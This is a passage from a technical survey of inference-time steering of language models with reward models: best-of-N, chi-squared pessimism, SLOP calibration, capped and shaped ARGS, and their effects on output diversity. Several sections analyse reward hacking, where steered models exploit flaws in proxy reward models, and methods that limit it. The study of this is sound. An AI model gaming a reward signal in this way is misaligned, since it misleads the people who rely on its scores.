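With the best N, the total is about (C·ε²)^(1/3), while the lower bound grows as (C·ε²)^(1/2). Making ε eight times smaller would cut the lower bound to an eighth, but the guarantee for best-of-N only to a quarter. A better proof could not close this gap, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which best-of-N loses roughly ε^(2/3). Even a developer who knows both C and ε can't choose an N that is close to optimal on every such problem.

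Best-of-N comes close to the optimum when the comparison policy raises the probability of all good responses by a similar factor. In the example above, each correct answer becomes 16 times as likely, so a modest multiple of 16 draws is enough. But suppose the comparison policy produces one excellent response 1 time in 1,000, the base policy produces it 1 time in a million, and the two policies otherwise match. The coverage coefficient is only about 2, yet best-of-N needs about 1,000 draws to return that response as often as the comparison policy does. Drawing that many responses also makes it more likely that the proxy will overrate one of the others.

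### Pessimism through rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the usual KL penalty with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ p) = ½ · E_p[(π(y)/p(y) − 1)²]

This equals (C_π − 1)/2, where C_π is the coverage coefficient of the steered policy itself. The penalty therefore limits the quantity that determines how much damage a reward error can do. The policy that maximises the average proxy reward minus c times this divergence is

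π(y) = p(y) · max(0, (r(y) − h)/c)

where the cut-off h makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under the tilted distribution, a response's weight grows exponentially with its score. Here it grows in a straight line, and any response that scores below h gets no probability at all.

For example, suppose the base policy gives responses that score 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. With c = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.2 and the probabilities become 0%, 60% and 40%. A more cautious setting of c = 1 gives 35%, 48% and 17%, while c = 0.05 always picks the highest-scoring response.

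To sample from this policy, the system

1. draws N responses from the base policy and scores them,
2. finds the h for which the average of max(0, (r − h)/c) over those responses is 1,
3. goes through base responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and
4. returns the first response it accepts, or an ordinary base response if it accepts none.

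With c = 0.2 in the example, the largest weight is 4. The system always accepts a response that scores 1, accepts one that scores 0.5 with a probability of 37.5%, and needs four draws on average.

Extra draws make this sampling more accurate but don't strengthen the steering, which depends on c. Huang and colleagues prove that with c = ε/√C the loss stays within a constant factor of the lower bound if N is large enough. With C = 16 and ε = 0.1, c is 0.025, and no response can become more than 41 times as likely as before. A KL penalty of the same strength could in principle multiply a response's probability by up to e⁴⁰. Huang and colleagues add that on some problems the tilted distribution can't match the chi-squared guarantee at any strength.

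They describe the method as "scaling-monotonic", which is slightly too strong. Its results can't fall below the guaranteed level, but they can still get worse as N grows if they start out above it.

### Results with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, on the harder MATH problems, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used four reward models, ranging in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, built on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, so a rise from 50% to 55% appears as 10. Both methods could use up to 8,192 responses per question.

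| Base policy and task | Best-of-N, OASST | Pessimism, OASST | Best-of-N, ARMO-RM | Pessimism, ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3.3 | 3.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −5.6 | −0.7 | 16.2 | 21.1 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1 | 4.2 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1 | 10.3 | 102.1 | 91.4 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | −1.7 | 1.3 | 22.2 | 24.6 |

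The standard errors are 1–2 points on GSM8K but 4–10 points on the other tasks, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The pessimistic method's clearest gains come with the weak reward model, where best-of-N made Mistral-7B worse than no steering on both mathematics tests and the pessimistic method made it slightly better. With ARMO-RM, the pessimistic method did worse than best-of-N, by more than ten points on GSM8K with Mistral-7B. With a third reward model, LLAMA-RM, the two methods did about equally well on every task.

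Huang and colleagues examined the reward models' scores for about 20,000 answers to one GSM8K question. ARMO-RM gave its highest scores to correct answers, so drawing more responses could only help. For such a question, a method that sometimes accepts lower-scoring answers discards useful information.

The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues chose its penalty c for the best result but did not tune N for best-of-N. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when they tune N. They attribute this to tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, since tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case. A test that measures degrees of quality, for example by checking each step of a proof, might separate the methods more clearly. The only experiment of this sort used 128 open-ended questions from AlpacaEval with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and it was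 too noisy to show a difference.

### Favouring typical responses

A response that exploits a flaw in the reward model is often unusual, so a system can look for a response that scores well and also resembles the others in the batch. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, choose the response with the highest value of

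r(y) + γ · (average similarity between y and the N sampled responses)

One method scores each response by adding its reward to γ times its average similarity to the other responses, then picks the response with the highest total. It measures similarity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. With γ = 0 this is ordinary best-of-N, and with a very large γ it always picks the most typical response. Suppose one response has a reward of 3.0 and an average similarity of 0.3, and another has a reward of 2.8 and an average similarity of 0.8. Best-of-N picks the first, but at γ = 1 the totals are 3.3 and 3.6, so this method picks the second.

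Jinnai and colleagues prove that the most typical response is the one with the smallest Wasserstein distance from the sampled responses. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, with similar texts counted as close together.

They also tried adding a multiple of log p(y) to the score, but this usually failed to improve on best-of-N. Wang and colleagues point out that this likelihood term corresponds to the base exponent in a tempered product. One problem is that likelihood depends on exact wording. "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." mean the same thing but count as completely different responses. Another problem is that differences in log-likelihood can easily overwhelm a reward gap of a few points. For one question about Broadway actors, the KL divergence of a policy that always gives a particular sampled response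 ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats across 128 responses. These differences probably reflect length more than quality, since every additional token lowers a response's probability.

As evidence that similarity is a better measure, Jinnai and colleagues show that responses farther from the centre of the batch have lower average similarity, with correlations of −0.57 to −0.85. But they calculate both quantities from the same type of numerical representation, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. The correlation also does not show that typical responses are better. If most of the base policy's responses share a mistake, the similarity term will favour the mistake.

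The experiments used Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B with up to 128 responses per instruction. The proxy rewards had rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the gold reward, which was itself another reward model. With these proxies, the regularised method outperformed best-of-N in a wide range of settings. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara and Uchibe, 2025) later added a randomised version with a worst-case guarantee. It also reports that a simpler rule, which regularises by sentence length, did better than the earlier methods in its experiments. If this result holds up, much of the similarity term's effect may be to prevent the selection of unusually long or short responses.

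### Setting the exponents with known answers

Wang and colleagues use a small set of questions with gold labels to find out how far to trust each model. They call a product of several models with freely chosen exponents a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. With one base policy and one reward model, it is the tempered product with exponents α and β. Their calibration procedure works as follows:

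1. For each of 200 questions, draw candidate answers from the base policy, score them with every model and check them against the known answer.
2. Set all the exponents to 1.
3. Calculate how often the pool would choose each candidate, and from this the average gold reward.
4. Change the exponents slightly in the direction that raises the average, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for 500 rounds.

If one model is right on every calibration question, raising its exponent always helps and the procedure never converges, so an optional penalty discourages large exponents. In Wang and colleagues' notation, HedgeTune fixes α at 1 and adjusts only β, which it keeps at or above 0.

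In the science-question experiment with the artificial proxy, the base policy LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled an answer from its distribution and 66.1% when it gave its most likely answer. Calibration set α close to zero when the proxy was very accurate, so the answers depended almost entirely on the proxy, and set it higher when the proxy was mediocre. On the remaining 4,041 questions, the calibrated pool generally did better than either the base policy or the proxy alone.

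A negative β helped when the proxy's accuracy fell below about 40%, which is roughly what guessing achieves on these questions. On a question with two options, a proxy that scores the wrong one higher 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, as long as the system reverses its ranking. When β was limited to zero or more, the system could at best ignore the proxy. Real reward models are rarely wrong so consistently. One that overrates long answers may still score most short ones correctly, and a single negative exponent would reverse its scoring of both.

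### Why correlated models add little

A negative exponent can also suit a better-than-chance model whose mistakes overlap with those of a stronger one. If both models overrate wordy solutions, subtracting part of the weaker model's score removes some of the shared bias and may leave most of the stronger model's information. Under Wang and colleagues' assumption that the models' scores follow a joint normal distribution, the best exponents are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ lists each model's average margin in favour of the correct answer and Σ is the covariance matrix of those margins. For example, if two models have average margins of 1 and 0.2, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the best exponents are in the ratio 3 to −1.

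The same theory shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of more models. For m equally good models whose margins have a mean of 1, a variance of σ² and a correlation of η, the accuracy on two-option questions is

Φ( √( m / (σ² · (1 + η(m − 1))) ) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose σ² = 4, so that each model alone is right 69% of the time:

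| Number of models | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 84% | 74% |
| 16 | 98% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 76% |

With a correlation of 0.5, using 16 models instead of 4 quadruples the computation but gains less than two points. A developer who wants to correct a reward model's mistakes may therefore gain more from adding one model trained on different data than from adding several similar to the first.

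### Calibration on school mathematics

Wang and colleagues tested larger pools on GSM8K with four small language models: Gemma-3-1B, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-3.5-mini. One model served as the base policy and generated up to 200 candidate solutions. All four then scored the candidates by their average log-probability per token. Hard selection takes the candidate with the highest calibrated score, while SLOP sampling picks one at random, with probabilities based on the scores. The best baseline is the best-performing version of best-of-N that uses either one model's score or the plain sum of all four. The figures are percentages of correct answers on 1,119 questions not used for calibration, averaged over batches of 20 to 200 candidates.

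| Base policy | Plain sampling | Best baseline | SLOP sampling | SLOP, hard selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement over plain sampling comes from selecting among many candidates. Calibration adds 3.4 points with Gemma, less with the two Qwen models, and nothing with Phi-3.5. The comparison favors the baseline, because Wang and colleagues picked its best version after seeing the results.

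The gains for Gemma also depend on a much stronger model. With Gemma as the base policy, the calibrated exponents were 33.9 for Phi-3.5, 10.2 for Qwen3, 2.6 for Qwen2 and about zero for Gemma itself, so Phi-3.5 was in effect scoring Gemma's solutions. A single sample from Phi-3.5 is correct 81.5% of the time, and generating one takes far less computation than having Phi-3.5 score 200 of Gemma's solutions. With Qwen2 as the base policy, the exponents for Qwen2 and Gemma were both negative, which the theory allows for weak models with overlapping errors.

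Calculating the exponents directly as Σ⁻¹μ was less reliable. With Gemma, this method reached only 43.4%, slightly below plain sampling, though it matched or nearly matched the best baseline with the other three base policies. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to a covariance matrix that is hard to invert accurately, which happens when some of the scores are nearly redundant.

Averaging the log-probabilities per token prevents a preference for short solutions, but the chosen solutions then no longer follow the tempered product described by the theory. More importantly, both experiments test correctness with small models. They show that 200 labels can reveal which scores predict a right answer, but not whether 200 labels are enough for human preferences, where annotators disagree and a response can fail in many more ways. Wang and colleagues list safety objectives and larger models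 among the things still to test.

### ARGS under strong reward weights

All of these methods choose among complete responses. Token-level steering can do more damage because it applies the reward at every step. Khanov and colleagues had already found that a large reward weight makes ARGS produce broken text, but the reward also falls, so the failure is easy to notice. ARGS was also the token-level method in the earlier example, where the problem could not be seen from the reward because it rose while the win-or-tie rate fell below 40%. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* ran that test with Qwen3-8B on the HH dataset at reward weights from 0.5 to 2.0, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the 1,000 responses with unsteered ones. The failure appeared only at the higher weights.

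Capping the reward for each token prevented most of the reward hacking. With a cap of 5, any higher reward counts as 5. Caps of 5 and 2 both lowered the average reward, but at high reward weights they gave better win-or-tie rates than uncapped ARGS. With a cap of 2, no reward hacking was observed even at the highest weight, 2.0.

Capping rewards helps because it limits how much one step can change the odds between two tokens. If rewards lie between 0 and a cap B, one step can multiply those odds by at most e^(βB). At β = 2, that is about 55 with a cap of 2 and about 22,000 with a cap of 5. The experiment capped only high rewards, so a very negative score could still rule out a token. A low cap may also help partly by removing the reward model's influence, since candidates that all score above the cap receive the same reward and the choice between them depends only on the base policy.

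### Shaping the reward within the cap

Capping discards the differences between good responses. On SHP, a dataset of Reddit-style questions, a cap lowered the average reward of Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as without steering. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* therefore looks for the best way to assign rewards between 0 and B, treating the problem as a Stackelberg game in which a leader (whoever supplies the reward) moves first and a follower (the steered policy) responds.

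The solution gives a reward of B to responses whose original score is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold equals the average original score that the policy achieves when steered by these new rewards. Making a response more likely raises the average if its score is above the average and lowers it if its score is below, so the leader gains by setting each reward to either B or 0.

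The earlier base policy gives responses scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. With β = 1 and B = 2, the threshold is 0.57, so only the top response receives the reward. Its probability rises to 45%.

The paper presents this as proof that using the original reward directly is suboptimal, but the claim depends on holding the reward weight fixed. In its main example, a policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Tilting by those values raises the neutral answer to 23%, while shaped rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. Tripling the reward weight would have the same effect. At equal KL divergence, the tilted distribution earns the most expected reward, so shaping can't beat it. The threshold rule is optimal for a different constraint, a limit on how much steering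 can change the odds between any two responses.

In practice, the method replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve and estimates the threshold from ten candidates. For ARGS, this adds about 0.03 seconds to a response that takes roughly 14 seconds. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 rated shaped ARGS at least as good as ordinary ARGS.

| Base policy and dataset | Reward, unsteered | Reward, ARGS | Reward, shaped ARGS | Win-or-tie rate |
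|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, HH | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

These rates again count ties as successes. More convincingly, shaping still scored higher when a different reward model was used for scoring, although in one of three such tests the reward rose only from −4.58 to −4.52. Shaping also raised the reward with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, from −6.80 under ordinary ARGS to −6.31.

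Adding random noise to the scores hardly affected the shaped method. This is a weak test of whether the method protects against reward hacking, because random noise favours no particular kind of response. The threshold offers no protection because it relies on the reward model's ranking being correct, and only the cap allows for errors in that ranking.

### What each method must know in advance

| Method | Before use | For each prompt |
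|---|---|---|
| Tuned best-of-N | A value of N, chosen with gold scores | Sampled responses and proxy scores |
| InferenceTimePessimism | A penalty strength and the highest possible score | Sampled responses and proxy scores |
| Regularised best-of-N | A weight for similarity | The same, plus a model that compares meanings |
| SLOP | Gold labels, 200 questions in the experiments | Sampled responses and log-probabilities or scores from every model |
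| Capped ARGS | A cap and a reward weight | Next-token probabilities and a score for each candidate token |
| Shaped ARGS | A cap, a reward weight and the steepness of the curve | The same as capped ARGS |

SLOP is the only one of these methods whose standard procedure specifies exactly how to choose several settings at once from gold labels. The others leave the developer to choose one to three numbers, and choosing them sensibly still requires some evidence from outside the reward model. InferenceTimePessimism has a formula for its penalty, c = ε/√C, but estimating ε requires gold scores, and C depends on how often the base policy gives good responses to the prompt. A penalty that suits easy prompts will therefore be too strong for hard ones.

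Two hundred labels may also be too few to choose between similar settings. If a system is right about half the time, its measured accuracy on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points, about as large as SLOP's biggest gain over the best baseline. Comparing two settings on the same questions reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. A language-model judge could supply thousands of labels at little cost, but calibration would then increase the weight on any reward model whose mistakes the judge shares.

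## What happens to diversity

Calibration looks for the settings with the highest average gold reward, but a system can score well on that average by giving many users the same good answer. Steering often makes answers more repetitive, and how much depends on the combination rule, the steering strength and how diversity is defined.

### Kinds of variety and how to measure them

Per-prompt diversity is the variety among a system's answers to the same prompt, which matters to someone who wants ten names for a café. Across-prompt diversity is the variety among answers to different prompts. A system lacks it if its poems about the sea, taxes and grief all end on the same hopeful note. Viewpoint diversity is the extent to which answers to a contested question represent the range of views people hold. Ten essays lack it if they all argue for the same position, even if every sentence is different.

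Most studies measure variety of wording or meaning:

| Measure | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | The number of different words and short phrases | Whether different phrases mean the same thing |
| 1 − self-BLEU | How little the responses overlap in wording | The same |
| Embedding distance | How far apart the responses' meanings are, using lists of numbers that represent them | Small changes that matter, such as a different digit |
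| Semantic entropy | How evenly responses spread over groups with different meanings | Differences within a group |
| Token-level entropy | Uncertainty about each next token | Whether different tokens lead to different answers |

These measures can disagree badly. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA. All ten answers fell into a single group on 40% of the questions when grouped by word overlap, but on 79% when grouped by embeddings. Users may want every answer to a factual question to have the same meaning, so this is not necessarily a fault.

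A method with lower token-level entropy can produce more diverse answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports a question-answering test in which the training method with the lowest token-level entropy produced the most functionally diverse answers and was the most likely to get at least one of 16 attempts right.

### Entropy under products and mixtures

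Entropy measures diversity well for a short list of actions, where every option is different. In the earlier delivery robot example, the base policy has an entropy of 0.82 nats and the preference policy 0.74. Their product with exponents of 1 has an entropy of 0.50 nats, lower than either policy, while their equal mixture has 1.08, higher than either.

The product's entropy drops because of sharpening. With both exponents at ½, it is 0.88 nats, slightly higher than either policy's. Multiplying two policies can therefore increase variety when they favour different options.

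A mixture's entropy is never below the weighted average of its parts' entropies, which is 0.78 nats here. This average is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen which policy the coin toss selected. Hiding the coin can't make the action easier to predict. In symbols,

H(π) = (1 − w)·H(p) + w·H(q) + (1 − w)·KL(p ‖ π) + w·KL(q ‖ π)

and neither KL divergence can be negative. The mixture can still be less varied than the base policy. If the preference policy always took the path, the equal mixture's entropy would be 0.72 nats.

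Much of the mixture's extra variety is of little use. The mixture crosses the lawn or stays put 58% of the time, and each of these actions fails one goal completely. A mixture also preserves actions that neither goal favours. If both policies assigned a 5% probability to spinning in circles, every mixture would spin 5% of the time, while the product with exponents of 1 would spin only 1.3% of the time.

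Most of the entropy gap between the mixture and the product disappears when both satisfy the preference equally well. The mixture needs w = 0.81 to match the preference score of the product with exponents of ½, and its entropy is then 0.97 nats, against 0.88 for the product. At that weight, the mixture stays put 42% of the time, compared with 24% for the product, and its task score is lower.

### Two equally good answers

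Suppose two answers have the same reward, and the base policy gives one of them 99% of the time and the other 1%. The tilted distribution multiplies both probabilities by the same e^(βr), so the ratio remains 99 to 1 at every β. The base exponent α does change the ratio, to 9,801 to 1 with α = 2 and to about 10 to 1 with α = 0.5.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this property to argue that training may cause "mode collapse", where a model gives only a few kinds of answer, even when optimisation is perfect. Researchers often blame imperfect optimisation, but the exact solution may itself be narrow. If a rare good answer and a common one earn equal rewards, the rare one stays just as rare relative to the common one. If rewards differ, training can eliminate all but the highest-reward answers. With a KL penalty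 of λ = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³.

The rare answer would need a reward advantage of λ·log 99, or 4.6λ, to be as likely as the common one. In one of their simulations, the rarer answer scores 1.0 and the more common one 0.75, and the base policy is about 6.7 times as likely to give the more common answer. The exact solution favours the more common answer when λ is above 0.132 and the rarer one when λ is below that. Each answer keeps at least a quarter of their combined probability only if λ is between roughly 0.08 and 0.31.

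Reversing the KL penalty to KL(p ‖ π), which is often suggested to discourage the policy from dropping answers, still leaves answers with equal rewards in their base ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under this penalty has probabilities proportional to p(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward.

The argument about unequal rewards seems right, but it matters less for mild steering. The ARGS and PARGS tests described earlier used reward weights of 0.5 to 2.5, whereas λ = 0.001 corresponds to β = 1,000. This comparison is rough, because token-level methods apply their weight repeatedly and reward scales differ. When rewards are equal, steering doesn't really cause a collapse, since the good answers remain as varied relative to one another as before.

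Actual training can reduce diversity more than the exact solution does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a random number, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing a single number, usually 1, which the base policy already favoured. Preserving the base policy's ratio would have left some variety, unless that policy almost never wrote 2. One explanation, from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a network can easily learn one valid answer token by token, but has difficulty spreading probability correctly over all of them. With a weak KL penalty, training therefore tends towards a single answer. A sampler that reweights the base policy's own responses doesn't have this difficulty.

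*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The two equally good answers would each have a 50% chance.

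### When annotators disagree

Steering can also reduce viewpoint diversity by exaggerating the majority's lead. In the earlier example, annotators who split 73/27 between two answers produced a reward gap of 1. If the base policy gives both answers equally often, tilting with β = 1 reproduces that split, but with β = 10 the majority's answer becomes 22,000 times as likely as the minority's.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and DPO amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude in such cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the extreme case, with no KL penalty, "preference collapse".

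A mixture of two policies, one tuned for each group, would represent both groups in proportion if it used the second policy with a probability of 27%. However, each user would receive one group's preferred answer at random, which serves users poorly when their own preferences are known.

### The base policy may already be narrow

A model has usually been through several rounds of fine-tuning before a developer steers it, and these may already have removed much of the variety in its responses. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) sampled 50 responses per prompt from models at successive stages of training, including Olmo 3 32B and a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model. The responses were already similar after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and they became more alike through the later alignment stages.

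*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured the semantic entropy of model-written stories beginning "Once upon a time". Instruction-tuned models scored far below the pretrained models they came from. In most cases their stories also became less varied as model size increased.

Low diversity limits best-of-N, because if all the candidates have the same meaning, the reward model can only choose between wordings. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) finds that prompting the policy in varied ways improves best-of-N on reasoning, mathematics and code, as long as the variations don't distort the task. The same variety does not help majority voting, which relies on correct answers agreeing.

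### Diversity under best-of-N

Theory gives a rough idea of how much per-prompt variety best-of-N removes. Suppose a base policy has 100,000 equally likely responses with different scores. Best-of-16 reduces the entropy by exactly the KL divergence of the steered policy from the base policy, which is 1.84 nats. This leaves the same entropy as about 16,000 equally likely responses. A tilted distribution with the same divergence would lose just as much entropy.

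Near-ties are a bigger problem for best-of-N because it ignores the size of reward gaps. If two answers are equally likely and one scores 0.001 points higher, best-of-16 returns the lower-scoring one only once in 65,536 attempts, on average. Soft best-of-N would return each about half of the time at β = 1. A gap that small is probably noise, so best-of-N can lose variety without improving quality.

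The best-known measurements are from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-16. They measured per-prompt diversity over 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and across-prompt diversity over one summary of each post.

RLHF produced much less varied responses to the same prompt than supervised fine-tuning did, measured by both distinct n-grams and embedding distance. The loss of variety across different prompts was smaller. A third measure, which counts contradictions between responses, showed no meaningful difference. Best-of-16 sampling, which uses the reward model to pick one of 16 responses, was about as varied across prompts as supervised fine-tuning, or more so, on the first two measures. RLHF's loss of variety across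 prompts therefore can't be due to the reward model alone.

This result is weak evidence about how much repeated answers to one prompt vary, because the main comparison of per-prompt diversity includes only RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. Best-of-16 could produce different summaries for different posts but nearly the same summary each time it is given the same post. The findings also come from short texts. In preliminary tests on instruction following, where responses are longer, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity.

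A stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and per-prompt diversity instead of restoring the lost variety. This is surprising if the penalty simply pulls the policy back toward a more varied starting point, and Kirk and colleagues leave the cause open.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) measures diversity in text from a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a statistical watermark, dividing the number of different words by the total number of words in all the outputs. Best-of-2 raised this ratio from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one watermark and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with another. The paper concludes that selection preserves variety across prompts, and argues that this is the variety users experience. But choosing between two candidates is very weak steering, and the ratio tends to rise when responses get shorter. People who ask for several ideas, or who ask the same question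 as thousands of others, will also notice how much the responses to a single prompt vary.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy follows from splitting the KL penalty into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does:

−KL(π ‖ p) = H(π) + E_π[log p(y)]

The first term rewards variety and the second rewards responses that are likely under the base policy. The paper proves that the resulting optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability and describes this as avoiding mode collapse. This guarantee is weak because even a probability of one in 10⁴³ satisfies it.

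*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives entropy and likelihood under the base policy separate weights, a and b, so that a developer can ask for more variety without changing the pull towards the base policy. The best policy is then the tempered product with α = b/a and β = 1/a, so asking for relatively more variety means setting α below 1.

In the robot example, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 while leaving the preference policy's exponent at 1 raises the product's entropy from 0.50 to 0.67 nats. The task score falls from 0.71 to 0.59 because the robot stays put 27% of the time instead of 12%. For text, the loss in quality can be far larger. Suppose the base policy spreads a total probability of one in a million over 10⁹⁴ gibberish responses. Applying α = 0.5 to whole responses raises the weight of each gibberish response from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰, and together they outweigh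 all sensible answers by about 10⁴⁴ to 1 unless the reward model penalises them enormously.

Wang and colleagues' version of soft best-of-N avoids most of this danger because it chooses only among responses sampled from the base policy. But it can't recover an answer missing from the batch. An answer with a base probability of 1% appears among 16 draws only 15% of the time, so no choice of α can make it more common than that.

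GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, called MARA, changes the reward of good answers only. It takes the good answer z that the base policy finds most likely, and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + λ·( log p(z) − log p(y) )

In the exact solution, the added term cancels the base policy's preference, so all good answers become equally likely. In the two-answer example, the rare answer gets a bonus of 4.6λ and the ratio becomes 1 to 1.

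MARA was tested by training Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions, with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, as baselines. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Reward, training model | Reward, separate model | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
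| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA's gain on its training reward is 3–5% smaller than RLOO's, but it scores higher on the separate reward model. The number of functionally distinct answers rose most with the reversed penalty, by about twice the standard error of the difference. Embedding distance did not improve and stayed below the untrained model's. The ordinary algorithms increased the variety of wording while reducing the variety of meaning, so n-gram counts alone would make the trained model look more diverse.

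Giving whole responses equal probability has drawbacks that don't appear in the two-answer example. An idea with a million phrasings would receive far more probability than one with ten. A bizarre response that the reward model wrongly places above the threshold would become as likely as an ordinary good one. MARA requires only rewards and base log-probabilities, so a developer could try it with soft best-of-N, but GX-Chen and colleagues tested it only in training.

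Two other training methods add an explicit incentive for variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* rewards diversity only in responses that pass a quality threshold set for each prompt, which should discourage a model from gaining variety by writing worse responses. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports more variety than ordinary RLHF in both wording and meaning, with similar reward-model scores on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-7B.

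Some methods aim to increase diversity at inference time, without changing the model's weights. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) combines a model from before alignment with its aligned version during generation, aiming for the variety of the first and the quality of the second. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) steers groups of candidates toward different meanings, and reports gains in both diversity and quality when best-of-N chooses among them. In *G2*'s (2025) tests, a prompt that asked for diverse answers produced more distinct ones than the paper's own decoding method, but their quality was much lower.

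*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) samples an intent and then a response, so a developer can use a high temperature for the intent and a lower one for the wording. It plots reward against diversity, measured as 1 − self-BLEU, to compare settings at equal diversity. Where diversity was above 0.8, using a higher temperature for intents gave over 25% more reward at some points than using equal temperatures. On another benchmark, the higher intent temperature made no difference.

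None of these experiments compares best-of-N, soft best-of-N and token-level guidance at equal reward, so a method may appear to preserve variety only because it steers less. A fair test would tune each method to the same gold reward on the same base policy, then measure the variety of its final answers to each prompt. Such results may be scarce partly because they require so much computation. Drawing 16 final answers from best-of-16 takes 256 responses per prompt, or 128,000 for a test set the size of Kirk and colleagues'.
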